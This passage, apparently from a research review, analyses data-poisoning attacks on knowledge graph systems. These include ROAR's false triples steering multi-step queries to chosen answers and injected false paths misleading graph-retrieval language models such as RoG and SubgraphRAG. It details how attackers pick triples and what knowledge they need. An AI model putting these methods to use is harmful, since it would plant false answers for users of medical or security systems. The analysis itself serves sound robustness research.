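| | ComplEx | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | ConvE | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| | TransE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The language model was not clearly better than earlier methods at choosing facts to inject. The older rule-based attack did more damage to DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, and on FB15k-237 only TransE scored well below its result for random additions. LLMAtKGE was much stronger at deletions on WN18RR, where it lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.14, compared with 0.20 for PLM-Attack and 0.22 for AnyBURL. Qwen3-8B is small by current standards, and a stronger model might choose better additions, but the experiments do not test this.

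### From link prediction to answers

All of these experiments score rankings of candidates for a single missing fact. A person who asks a question usually gets only the top answer, and an average over many rankings is a poor guide to whether an attack changes that answer. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 questions. If it pushes one right answer from first place to second, the MRR falls by just 0.0005, but the top answer to that question is now wrong. If it instead pushes 100 right answers from 10th place to 20th, the MRR falls ten times as far without any change to the top answers.

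The test facts are also missing from the graph. A system doesn't need to predict an answer that the graph already stores, so these results apply most directly to questions whose answers the graph lacks. The figures for birthplaces in Wikidata suggest that there are many such questions.

The attacks on inference patterns come closest to giving a chosen wrong answer, because they promote a specific decoy. But the program picks a decoy that suits its method, while an attacker who wants the answer "United Kingdom" can't choose the decoy this way. A real attacker could also ignore the test's ban on adding the decoy itself. Against a SPARQL query for "filmed in", adding (Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, London) works immediately. The inverse triple, which these attacks use as indirect evidence, does nothing unless the query also asks for "filming location of". A language model that retrieves the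 inverse triple, however, can treat it as a direct claim that the film was shot in London.

Measuring real answers would require care because retraining alone can change them. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) reports that even models with high overall scores make different individual predictions when only the random seed changes. To show that a false triple changed an answer, researchers would need to train several models with the triple and several without it.

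There is less evidence about multi-step questions. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2026) reports that a training method designed to withstand disturbances also improves multi-hop reasoning. This suggests that damage to the vectors could also affect answers to multi-step questions, but it does not show how often a deliberately chosen false triple would change the final answer.

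## How do false facts change the answers to multi-step logical queries?

Link prediction completes a single triple, but some systems use similar vectors to answer queries with several conditions. An error in one entity's vector then carries over into every later step. Most of what researchers know about poisoning these systems comes from ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations), the 2023 attack by Xi and colleagues described in the BusyBox example above.

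### From a question to a vector

Their running example is the question "how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks?" In a DDoS attack, many machines flood a target with traffic. The question contains three conditions, written here with question marks for the unknown entities:

- (BusyBox, targeted by, ?malware)
- (DDoS, launched by, ?malware)
- (?malware, mitigated by, ?answer)

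The conditions form a small graph in which a path from BusyBox and a path from DDoS meet at the unknown malware, and a last hop leads from there to the answer. In the example, the malware is Mirai and the answer is a credential reset, which means changing the passwords on the affected devices.

*Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) introduced GQE, a method that turns a multi-step logical query into a vector using two learned operators. Projection follows a relation from one or more entities to the entities it links to. Intersection combines several conditions on the same unknown entity.

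projection: q′ = R q
intersection: q′ = W × mean(N(q₁), …, N(qₙ))
score of entity v = cos(q, v)

R is a matrix that the model learns for each relation, N is a small neural network, and W is a matrix for each type of entity. The model applies the operators one after another, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of conditions.

*Privacy-Preserved Neural Graph Databases* (2023) describes a simpler version in which projection adds a vector for the relation, as in TransE, so a query can be followed in one dimension. Suppose Mirai is at position 2 and BrickerBot is at 6. BrickerBot also targets BusyBox, but it launches PDoS attacks, which permanently damage devices. Projecting from BusyBox along "targeted by" gives 4, halfway between the two. Projecting along "launched by" gives 2 from DDoS and 6 from PDoS. Intersection takes the average, and "mitigated by" adds 10. The credential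 reset that works against Mirai is at 12, and the remedy for BrickerBot is at 16.

BusyBox and DDoS: (4 + 2)/2 + 10 = 13, closest to the credential reset
BusyBox and PDoS: (4 + 6)/2 + 10 = 15, closest to BrickerBot's remedy

Both answers are right, although neither result lands exactly on the remedy.

A single point is an awkward way to represent a set such as "all malware that targets BusyBox". Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020), in *Query2box*, therefore represent a query as a box, with a centre and a size in each dimension, and treat the entities inside it as the answers. A topic entity starts as a box of size zero. Projection moves the box and enlarges it, so that the box for BusyBox can take in both Mirai and BrickerBot. Intersection places a smaller box at a weighted average of the centres. The model ranks entities by

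distance = distance to the box + α × distance within the box, where 0 < α < 1

so an entity anywhere inside the box counts as fairly close. Query2Box can also handle "or", by computing a separate box for each alternative.

These operators only approximate logic. Hamilton and colleagues prove that GQE can reproduce the exact answers that a graph contains, but the proof requires vectors with about as many entries as the graph has entities. In practice, the vectors have a few hundred entries for tens of thousands of entities. *Neural, Symbolic and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) points out that both GQE and Query2Box can miss answers that follow logically from the graph. An attacker can exploit this approximation because a wrong answer only has to end up close to the query's vector, even if it doesn't satisfy every condition.

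### How ROAR chooses its false facts

In the backdoor attack on BusyBox queries, the attacker wants the system to recommend a credential reset regardless of what else is in the query. A single false triple, (PDoS, launched by, Mirai), would add this answer to the results of a SPARQL query about PDoS attacks, but not to those of a query about another kind of attack. The attacker can affect all of these queries at once by moving the vector for BusyBox.

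The attacker first builds a substitute system on their partial copy of the graph. They use the same type of embedding as the real system (boxes, for example) but have to guess the real system's exact design. They train the substitute on queries sampled from the copy.

Next, the program works out where the vectors ought to be for the attack to succeed. It adjusts only the vectors of the topic entities in the chosen pattern and of their neighbours, on the assumption that a few false facts will hardly move anything farther away. It minimises a loss with two parts:

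loss = average over target queries of Δ(q, a) + λ × average over other queries of Δ(q, right answer)

Δ(q, a) is the distance between the vector that the system computes for query q and the vector of the target answer a. The first term pulls target queries towards the target answer. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps all other queries near their correct answers.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the attacker shifts BusyBox by 3 to the left, so that projecting from it gives 1 instead of 4.

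BusyBox and PDoS: (1 + 6)/2 + 10 = 13.5, closest to the credential reset

As a side effect, the shift also moves the query of a user who asks only which malware targets BusyBox. That query now has the position 1, which is close to Mirai but 5 away from BrickerBot. The second part of the loss penalises such changes.

The attacker can't edit the real system's vectors, so the program then looks for false triples that would produce roughly the same shift after training. It lists possible triples with one end among the adjusted entities and scores each by how well it agrees with the new positions:

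fitness of (h, r, t) = −Δ(projection of h along r, t)

Here, a triple in which BusyBox is targeted by some malware at position 1 would score very well. The list includes only triples whose relation already links entities of those two categories somewhere in the graph. For example, (DDoS, launched by, BrickerBot) qualifies because "launched by" links attacks to malware. This rules out absurd triples such as one CRIAGE selected, which gave Amsterdam as a municipality's gender. The program keeps the triples with the highest fitness, up to the budget. It scores each triple without accounting for how they affect one another, so a very large budget can weaken the attack.

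Finally, the attacker plants the triples in the sources the operator uses to build the graph. Zhang and colleagues' attack on link prediction also chose a harmful shift before looking for triples that would cause it, but ROAR derives the shift from whole queries.

Xi and colleagues change the loss to push target queries away from their correct answers when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. Confusingly, they call this variant "targeted" and the variant in which the attacker chooses the answer "backdoor".

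### What the attack achieved

Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on four graphs. The threat graph, with 178,000 entities and 996,000 facts, combines public reports of software vulnerabilities with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The medical graph has 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts from three biomedical collections. The other two are the standard extracts of Freebase and WordNet. The researchers used Query2Box for the threat graph, GQE for the medical graph, and KG2E, which represents each entity as a probability distribution, for Freebase and WordNet.

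Each test used up to 1,800 queries containing the chosen pattern and the same number without it. The researchers had removed the facts behind these queries from the graph, so the systems had to infer the answers. Without an attack, the systems ranked the right answer in the top five for 70 percent of Freebase queries and 87 to 100 percent of queries on the other graphs. The attacker could add 100 triples, and the partial copy contained 70 percent of the facts in the threat graph and half of those in each of the other graphs.

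ROAR can also use misleading evidence in the query. BrickerBot's developer might add a DDoS feature to the malware so that an analyst who sees it includes "launches DDoS attacks" in the query. This requires no false facts in the graph, and the evidence is genuine. In the one-dimensional example, the extra condition would pull the average towards Mirai. The table shows the share of target queries for which the target answer reached the top five (Hits@5).

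| Query | No attack | False facts only | Misleading evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat: vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Threat: mitigation | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Medical: diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Medical: treatment | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The paper's introduction highlights a success rate of over 0.97 on the medical system, but that attack combined false facts with up to two pieces of misleading evidence in each query. With false facts alone, the success rate was 0.86 for treatments and 0.37 for diagnoses. Still, the attack added only 100 false triples to a graph of 5.6 million, and two older link-prediction attacks that the researchers adapted did much worse with the same number. The better of them reached 0.36 for treatments and 0.22 for diagnoses.

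The target answer can also reach the top five without ranking first. Xi and colleagues do not report how often it came first, but their other figures give a range. For treatments with false facts alone, the target answer had an MRR of 0.59 and a Hits@5 of 0.86, so it came first for roughly 26 to 53 percent of the queries. Even with misleading evidence, the share was at most about 65 percent. A doctor who reads a ranked list might be misled even when the target answer is not first, but a system that shows only the top answer would be wrong less often than the Hits@5 score suggests.

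Each row of the table also covers only one pattern and one target answer. In the treatment test, the attacker wanted patients with a sore throat to get throat lozenges. This answer was already in the top five for a tenth of the queries before the attack, more than for any other target, and it is not a dangerous recommendation. The Freebase result is more striking in this respect, because the attacker made *The Communist Manifesto* a leading answer to queries involving the degree of Doctor of Medicine.

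When the aim was only to displace the right answers, with any wrong answer acceptable, false facts alone lowered the right answers' Hits@5 from 0.98 to 0.72 for vulnerabilities and from 0.67 to 0.33 on Freebase, but only from 0.78 to 0.68 for treatments. Treatment queries were therefore the easiest for promoting a chosen answer but the hardest for displacing the right one. Xi and colleagues attribute the differences between their two specialist graphs to structure. A treatment is linked to 16.2 diagnoses on average, whereas a mitigation is linked to 0.64 vulnerabilities. It seems plausible that having so many links lets a treatment come close to many queries, which would make a chosen treatment easier to promote and a right one harder to displace.

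False facts alone had little effect on queries without the pattern. They lowered Hits@5 by at most 0.04 and MRR by at most 0.05, while the adapted attacks lowered them by up to 0.11 and 0.12. These figures are averages, though, and most of the queries probably had little connection to the poisoned entities. The averages are therefore weak evidence of the effect on queries that mention the same topic entity without containing the pattern, such as the one about which malware targets BusyBox.

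An earlier version of the attack had a weaker effect, measured by how often the target answer ranked first. In *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021) asked a medical system which relation holds between a drug and a disease, and tried to make it answer "biomarker of" for all drugs that act on the nervous system. Adding 400 false facts raised the share of queries with the target answer in first place from 0 to 10 percent. For queries about drugs and genes, the share rose from 4 to 7 percent. The researchers had attached the false facts to the category "Nervous System" instead of to the drugs themselves, so the effect had to travel one step farther in the graph. The attack was also weaker for drugs with more recorded properties.

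In the 2021 tests on threat data, misleading additions to the query never produced the target answer without false facts. In every test in the 2023 version, they did so more often than false facts did. This may be because the earlier program looked for additions close to the right answer, while the later one starts from the target answer and works backwards to evidence that would point to it.

### How much must the attacker know?

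To simulate partial knowledge of the graph, Xi and colleagues removed random facts from the attacker's copy. The attack lost little effectiveness as long as the copy contained at least half of the real graph's facts for the medical graph, Freebase and WordNet, or about 70 percent for the threat graph. On Freebase, for example, halving the copy lowered Hits@5 by less than 0.15. Below roughly 30 percent, or 50 percent for the threat graph, the attack became much weaker, probably because the substitute system no longer resembled the real one around the poisoned entities.

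Random removal may make the attack easier than it would be in practice. It leaves part of almost every entity's neighbourhood intact, whereas an outsider might know all the public vulnerability reports and nothing about a company's own data.

Some of this hidden data may be recoverable. *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (Xi, 2025) describes KGX, an attack that reconstructs the private part of a system's graph from its answers to many queries. KGX works even if the system removes all private entities from its answers, because the answers about public entities still depend on the private facts. The reconstruction had over 94 percent precision and 90 percent recall, and the attack performed comparably on Google's Knowledge Graph. It recovers only how the private entities are connected, not their names. Xi suggests that this would be enough to prepare false facts, but did not test such an attack.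 Without the names, an attacker could probably still write false triples about nearby public entities.

The type of model turned out to matter more than its size. In the 2021 version, Xi and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute model with shorter or longer vectors and with fewer or more layers than the real one, and the results hardly changed. In 2023 they tried a different type of model altogether, with GQE standing in for Query2Box and the other way round. The attack then raised the target answer's Hits@5 by much less:

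| Query | Increase, same type | Increase, different type |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Threat: mitigation | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Medical: diagnosis | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Medical: treatment | 0.76 | 0.50 |

These figures are for false facts alone. Xi and colleagues conclude that the attack stays effective across models, and *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), a survey, calls it "highly adaptable". These descriptions are fair for the treatment queries, but in the other three cases the attack lost more than half of its effect. An attacker who does not know the type of model might be able to prepare false facts that work on several types, though neither version of ROAR tests this.

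### Conditions and path lengths

The 2021 paper also breaks down the results by the shape of the query. Its target queries ask which software vulnerability an attacker is exploiting, and all include a condition about the Android operating system. The false facts were meant to make the system name a specific, relatively minor Android vulnerability. In the table, each path is one chain of conditions from a topic entity to the answer, and the numbers are the MRR of the target answer when the attack used only false facts. Without the attack, the MRR was 0.00 in every case.

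| Paths in the query | Longest path: 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The attack was weaker when the query had more paths, because each path adds a constraint on the answer and the false facts affect only one path. In the one-dimensional example with the conditions BusyBox and PDoS, the attacker had to shift BusyBox by more than 2 to change the answer. If the query contains another condition that points to BrickerBot, the unaffected conditions make up two thirds of the average, and the shift has to exceed 4. A user who describes an incident in detail is therefore better protected than one who asks a short question.

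Longer paths made the attack stronger, though most of the increase came with the second hop and the third hop added almost nothing. Each projection is slightly inaccurate, and the errors add up over several hops, so a long path locates the answer only roughly. The poisoned condition about Android is one hop long and comparatively precise, so it dominates the result.

The poisoned path, however, works best when it is short. Xi and colleagues also tried patterns that begin with an attack pattern, two hops from the vulnerability, or an attack technique, three hops from it. The false facts had less effect the farther they were from the answer, and in the 2021 tests they had little effect at three hops. An attacker would therefore do best with a topic entity one hop from the answer, in a query whose other conditions are few and linked to the answer indirectly.

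Removing entities from the graph gave little protection against false facts. Analysts sometimes ask about vulnerabilities that nobody has recorded yet, so the system has to estimate the missing step from similar cases. To imitate this, the researchers removed a quarter of the vulnerabilities and diagnoses from the graphs and asked about remedies for the missing ones. False facts alone raised the target answer's Hits@5 by 0.50 for mitigations and 0.61 for treatments, compared with 0.55 and 0.76 when the entities were present.

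All of these queries were already in logical form. A user would normally ask in ordinary words, and another program would have to translate the question, which could introduce errors. Xi and colleagues expect ROAR to fail on a different task, finding a path between two given entities, because the attacker would have to know which entities are on the path.

### Newer systems

GQE and Query2Box date from 2018 and 2020. By 2024, researchers were comparing new methods with many successors, including BetaE, ConE, FuzzQE, GNN-QE, CQD and QTO, as in *Complex Logical Query Answering by Calibrating Knowledge Graph Completion Models* (2024). Nobody appears to have published a test of ROAR, or of a similar attack, on any of these successors. The standard benchmarks reveal little about how such attacks would affect them, since most use a fixed, clean graph. *NGDBench* (2026) criticises these benchmarks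 for not testing how well systems cope with noise.

These designs may have different weaknesses. CQD and QTO split a query into single steps and combine the results, so an attack on link prediction might work on them one step at a time. UltraQuery can answer queries on graphs that were not in its training data. *One Model, Any Conjunctive Query* (2024) tested it on the web-derived graph NELL after training on queries about Freebase. Such a model can't rely on stored vectors for new entities, so it has to use the triples in the new graph. A false triple could therefore change its answers without any retraining, but ROAR's method of calculating where trained vectors should move would have to change.

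Later attacks on multi-step questions mostly concern systems that include a language model. The attack in *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), for example, targets relations that many questions share. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), which deals with AI agents, calls ROAR the closest earlier work but describes it as an attack that makes link prediction less accurate. This description is too narrow, since ROAR steers whole queries to a chosen answer. The paper argues more convincingly that defences designed for vectors cannot help an agent that reads facts directly from a database.

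Attackers can also change the question instead of the graph. Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, tested GNN-RAG, which retrieves a small piece of Freebase for each question, ranks its entities with a graph neural network and passes the best candidates to a language model. They had Llama 3.3 70B reword the questions in CWQ without changing the right answers, for example by reversing the order of the hops or adding a distracting condition. The distracting condition resembles ROAR's misleading evidence, except that the attacker here only wants the system to fail. Accuracy fell from 52.9 to 0.68 percent. When the researchers kept the piece of graph retrieved for the original question and changed only the wording given to the neural network, accuracy was 52.8 percent.

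Kumar and Mishra conclude that retrieval is the weak point because it stays tied to the original order of the hops. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their control, in which pieces of the graph retrieved for the original wording worked well with the new wording. The pieces retrieved for the two wordings also overlapped heavily, and 74 percent of those retrieved for the new wording still contained the right answer. Some of the collapse in accuracy may therefore come from how the researchers rebuilt the retrieved data. EPR-KGQA, a system that retrieves by matching patterns of relations, kept nearly all of its accuracy on the same questions.

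## How do false triples mislead a language model that retrieves from a graph?

A language model that retrieves from a graph can use a false triple without being retrained, unlike the systems that ROAR attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested how often this leads to wrong answers in four systems, which differ in what they retrieve and which model picks the answer.

### What the four systems retrieve

In RoG, the method described in *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), a language model first reads the question and writes a few relation paths that might lead to the answer, such as (filmed in, city of, part of) for the film question. A program follows each path from the topic entity and collects every match in the graph. The same model then uses the matches to answer the question. The researchers trained the model, a version of Llama-2-7B, to write paths and to answer questions, using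 the shortest paths between topic entities and known answers as examples of good paths.

GCR lists the paths first and brings in the language model afterwards. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a program collects the paths within a few hops of the topic entity and stores them in a prefix tree, which records how each path can continue from any given beginning. A small language model tuned on the graph then writes out paths token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and the tree blocks any token that would leave the graph:

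weight of the next token = the model's probability × C
C = 1 if some stored path begins this way, and 0 otherwise

The small model proposes several paths, each with an answer, and a general-purpose model picks the final answers. The paper claims "zero reasoning hallucination", meaning only that every path the small model writes exists in the graph. An injected triple is also in the graph, so the tree allows a path to United Kingdom just as it allows one to United States.

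G-Retriever looks for a small connected piece of the graph. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, compare the vector of the question with the vectors of all entities and links. On WebQSP, the three closest entities and five closest links receive prizes, with larger prizes for closer matches. The program then searches for the connected piece with the highest value of

total prizes − 0.5 × number of links

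This reduces the average extract from 1,371 entities to about 18. A Llama-2-7B model with fixed parameters receives the reduced extract both as text and as a vector computed by a graph neural network, and writes the answer.

In SubgraphRAG, from *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024), a small neural network scores each triple separately. It uses vectors for the question, head, relation and tail, along with numbers that describe how far the head and tail are from the topic entity. SubgraphRAG then passes the 100 highest-scoring triples, about 2.3 percent of the candidates, to a language model with no special training on graphs, whether or not the triples form a path.

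The program computes the distances by first giving the topic entity the value 1 and every other entity 0. In each round, an entity takes the average value of the entities that link to it, and the program repeats this in the opposite direction. In the toy graph, the 1 moves from the film to Manchester in the first round and to Massachusetts in the second. If an attacker adds (Manchester, city of, England), England also receives a 1 in the second round. The true and false triples then have the same head, relation and distances, so the network can distinguish them only by the text of their tails.

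### Building a false path

Zhao and colleagues' attacker may only add triples and sees neither the answering system nor the right answer. The attacker first asks GPT-4 for plausible-sounding wrong answers, which for the film question might include the United Kingdom, Canada and Ireland. A program then matches these suggestions to entities in the graph until it has five target answers. The targets must be the right type of entity, because a language model would probably ignore a person's name as an answer to a question about a country.

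Next, a language model trained on the graph predicts relation paths that a system might follow. Suppose it predicts (filmed in, city of, part of). The program follows all but the last hop, from the film to Manchester and on to Massachusetts, and attaches each target answer there:

Manchester by the Sea → *filmed in* → Manchester → *city of* → Massachusetts → *part of* → United Kingdom

The injected triple, (Massachusetts, part of, United Kingdom), is more obviously false than (Manchester, city of, England), which Zhao and colleagues use to illustrate the danger. Their procedure would not normally produce the subtler triple for this question, because it does not change the middle hops when the path already exists. A retriever could find either false path, but a language model should be able to reject the Massachusetts triple more easily.

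The attacker may add four triples for each target answer, or 20 per question. If the predicted paths have too few places to attach them, the program picks random entities as bridges. For a shorter path, (filmed in, part of), it could add (Manchester by the Sea, filmed in, Casey Affleck) and (Casey Affleck, part of, United Kingdom). Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the program used random bridges.

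The attacker predicts paths with the same model and instruction that RoG uses for planning. Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack still counts as black-box because the attacker never observes the running system. That is reasonable, since the model is public, but sharing the model gives the attacker an advantage against RoG in particular, because the false triples are likely to lie on the paths that RoG will search.

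The predictor had probably also been trained on many of the test questions. Li and colleagues, in their SubgraphRAG paper, found that more than half of WebQSP's test questions, or variants of them, appear in CWQ's training set, and vice versa. RoG's developers had trained the original model on both training sets. An attacker might predict the path less accurately for an unfamiliar question. When RoG's planner was trained only on WebQSP, the share of shortest-path triples it retrieved for CWQ questions fell from 62 to 30 percent.

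### How much did the answers get worse?

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested random edits. They took triples around the topic entity, replaced the entity at the other end with a random one, and again added 20 per question. The table shows F1, Hit (the share of questions with at least one right answer among those returned), and exact match, all in percent.

| Test | System | F1, no attack | F1, random | F1, attack | Hit, no attack | Hit, attack | Exact match, no attack | Exact match, attack |
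|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 85.9 | 75.6 | 45.8 | 8.9 |
| | GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 44.3 | 34.5 |
| | G-Retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 72.4 | 67.4 | 31.9 | 25.9 |
| | SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 51.3 | 27.5 |
| CWQ | RoG | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 | 64.9 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 26.7 |
| | GCR | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 36.8 | 31.4 |
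| | SubgraphRAG | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 | 56.6 | 50.9 | 41.6 | 32.9 |

G-Retriever has no CWQ results because processing the data would have taken over 100 hours. GCR and SubgraphRAG used GPT-3.5 to write their answers, while RoG and G-Retriever used their own models.

The attack did much more damage than random edits on WebQSP. The gap was smaller on CWQ, where random edits caused 27 to 43 percent of the loss in F1, depending on the system. Random edits are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they all touch the topic entity and so rarely attach a wrong answer to the end of a longer path. A harder baseline would attach random entities at the same places as the attack. Comparing the attack with that baseline would show how much choosing plausible answers adds to the damage.

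Exact match fell furthest. RoG lost 81 percent of its exact matches on WebQSP, and SubgraphRAG lost 46 percent. (The discussion in the 2025 preprint gives SubgraphRAG's losses as 65 percent on WebQSP and 34 percent on CWQ, but its own table gives 46 and 21 percent, which agree with the scores.)

The attack more often added wrong answers alongside right ones than replaced the right ones. RoG's precision on WebQSP fell from 74.0 to 34.2 percent, but its recall fell only from 76.1 to 63.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues formally define the attacker's goal as a set of answers that does not contain the right one. By the Hit scores, RoG gave no right answer to 14 percent of WebQSP questions before the attack and 24 percent after it. For the other three systems, this share rose by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

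The effect of a false triple probably depends on how many right answers a question has. Nearly half of the WebQSP questions have more than one, and 12 percent have at least ten. If someone asks which languages people speak in a country, a false triple can look like one more item for the list. For the film question, a second country contradicts the first, and the model has to choose or hedge. Zhao and colleagues do not report separate results for questions with a single right answer, so it is unclear how often the attack would make a system replace United States with United Kingdom. On CWQ, where 71 percent of the questions have one right answer, exact match fell less than on WebQSP for every system tested. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of CWQ, since a system that already answers many questions wrongly has fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

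### Did the systems give the attacker's answers?

A lower F1 doesn't show which wrong answers a system gave, so Zhao and colleagues also report their three measures for target answers: the share of returned answers that are targets (A-Precision), how often a target comes first (A-H@1), and the mean reciprocal rank of the highest-ranked target (A-MRR).

In one example, the question is which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. The place is Chile, and the accepted answers are Spanish and four indigenous languages. Before the attack, RoG found a path to Spanish and gave that answer. After the attack, it retrieved seven paths, six of them false. One false path gave Bachelet German nationality and led from there to the German language. The other five linked Chile directly to Italian, Portuguese, French, German and Dutch.

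RoG then answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order. Three of the four answers were targets, so A-Precision for this question is 0.75. Both other measures are 1 because a target came first. F1 fell only from 0.33 to 0.22, even though the answer became much worse, because RoG had missed four of the five accepted languages even before the attack. Hit stayed at 1 because Spanish was still in the list.

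Across all questions, the results in percent were:

| Test | System | A-Precision | A-H@1 | A-MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | RoG | 49.7 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| | GCR | 13.5 | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| | G-Retriever | 13.0 | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| | SubgraphRAG | 27.0 | 18.9 | 26.6 |
| CWQ | RoG | 46.1 | 43.2 | 48.1 |
| | GCR | 18.4 | 19.1 | 21.5 |
| | SubgraphRAG | 30.3 | 29.0 | 31.1 |

RoG ranked one of the attacker's answers first for about 43 percent of the questions on both tests. This rate is high, but the attacker had five targets and counted any of them as a success. Getting RoG to rank one specific answer first, such as "United Kingdom", would be harder.

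GCR and SubgraphRAG gave more target answers on CWQ than on WebQSP, even though their F1 fell less on CWQ. This can happen because an attack can replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't lower F1.

The table is harder to interpret because it has no scores for the unpoisoned graph. GPT-4 chose targets that were plausible mistakes, so a system might make some of them without any attack. Some targets could also be right answers to questions with long answer lists, since the attacker does not know the right answers and the paper describes no check for this. Neither problem is likely to explain RoG's scores, but they could account for some of the lower scores in the table.

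### Retrieving a false triple and believing it

Zhao and colleagues looked at RoG and SubgraphRAG more closely to see where the attack succeeded. They counted the questions for which each system retrieved an injected triple leading to a target answer, then counted how often a target appeared in the final answer to those questions.

The systems retrieved false triples for more than 90 percent of the questions. This is unsurprising for RoG, which collects every path that matches its plan and has no step for removing false ones. SubgraphRAG ranks its triples, but only by relevance to the question, and the injected triple (Massachusetts, part of, United Kingdom) is about as relevant to the film question as (Massachusetts, part of, United States). Twenty injected triples make up only about 0.5 percent of an average extract of 4,200 triples, but they could fill a fifth of the 100 places in SubgraphRAG's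 prompt.

The language model was harder to mislead than the retriever. On CWQ, when SubgraphRAG retrieved a target, the answer included a target only about half the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models use their own knowledge to filter out some false triples. This would fit the finding in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) that models often fall back on what they learned in training. In the Chile example, RoG retrieved both Dutch and Portuguese but left them out of its answer. When an answer did include a target, however, targets usually made up a large part of it.

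In a separate experiment by SubgraphRAG's developers, unhelpful triples made a model's answers worse even though they contained no planted answer. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 35.9 percent on WebQSP without any triples, and 21.2 percent with random triples from which the researchers had removed the right answers. The instruction to answer from the triples apparently kept the model from using some of what it had learned in training. With the triples that SubgraphRAG normally retrieves, it scored 70.6 percent, so the same reliance on the graph helps a lot when the graph is sound.

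Zhao and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the critical weakness. The evidence supports this insofar as neither retriever kept out many false triples. But a retriever can't easily tell from a triple's relevance whether it is true, and it would be hard to design one that filters out a triple with the wrong country while keeping one with a correct but unfamiliar country.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that G-Retriever's losses are small because the retrieved piece reaches the language model as a vector, which makes the attack harder to control. But G-Retriever also provides the piece as text, and the model clearly uses it, since Hits@1 on WebQSP fell from 70.5 to 57.0 percent when He and colleagues removed the text. A simpler possibility is that few injected triples remain after the reduction to about 18 entities, though Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often G-Retriever retrieved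 them.

### Are models trained on the graph easier to mislead?

RoG's final answers come from a model trained on the graph, and RoG did worst under attack. GCR uses such a model only to propose answers and did much better. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the answer-writing model explained much of the difference. To test this, they kept RoG's retrieved paths fixed and had six models write the answers. The table shows the results on WebQSP in percent, with the relative losses.

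| Model writing the answers | F1, no attack | F1, attack | Loss in F1 | Loss in Hits@1 | Loss in exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 41.0 | 22.8 | 44 | 42 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2 | 32.0 | 41 | 15 | 78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.5 | 36.2 | 36 | 44 | 88 |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 39 | 47 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 43 | 44 | 72 |
| RoG's own model | 70.3 | 38.1 | 46 | 39 | 81 |

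Zhao and colleagues conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning, but the models rank differently on F1 than on the other measures. RoG's model lost the most F1, both in percentage points and relative to its starting score, though the relative losses range only from 36 to 46 percent. It lost a smaller share of its Hits@1 than four of the other five models, and a smaller share of its exact matches than two of them.

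The most informative comparison is probably with Llama-2-7B-chat, because RoG's model is also a version of Llama-2-7B. Training on the graph raised F1 without an attack from 41 to 70 percent, while the relative loss under attack hardly changed, from 44 to 46 percent. Even on the poisoned graph, the trained model had the highest F1 of the six. These results provide only weak evidence that training on the graph made the model easier to mislead, although it could plausibly have increased the model's trust in false paths, since RoG's training used relation paths that led to right answers.

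Llama-3.1-8B's small loss in Hits@1 is measured from a score of 32.49 percent before the attack, which also looks suspicious. That score is far below the model's F1, while every other model's Hits@1 before the attack is at least as high as its F1. GPT-4's Hits@1 under attack is also exactly 32.49, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

The choice of retrieval system made a larger difference than the choice of model. With GPT-3.5 writing the answers on WebQSP, F1 fell by 10 percent in GCR, 25 percent in SubgraphRAG and 36 percent with RoG's paths. GCR's general-purpose model is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its resistance. GCR's small model may already favour true paths when it selects which ones to propose. After "Massachusetts, part of", for example, the prefix tree allows both countries, but the small model may well give United States a higher probability. RoG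 passes both paths on without choosing between them. The attacker also used RoG's own planner, which probably widened the gap.

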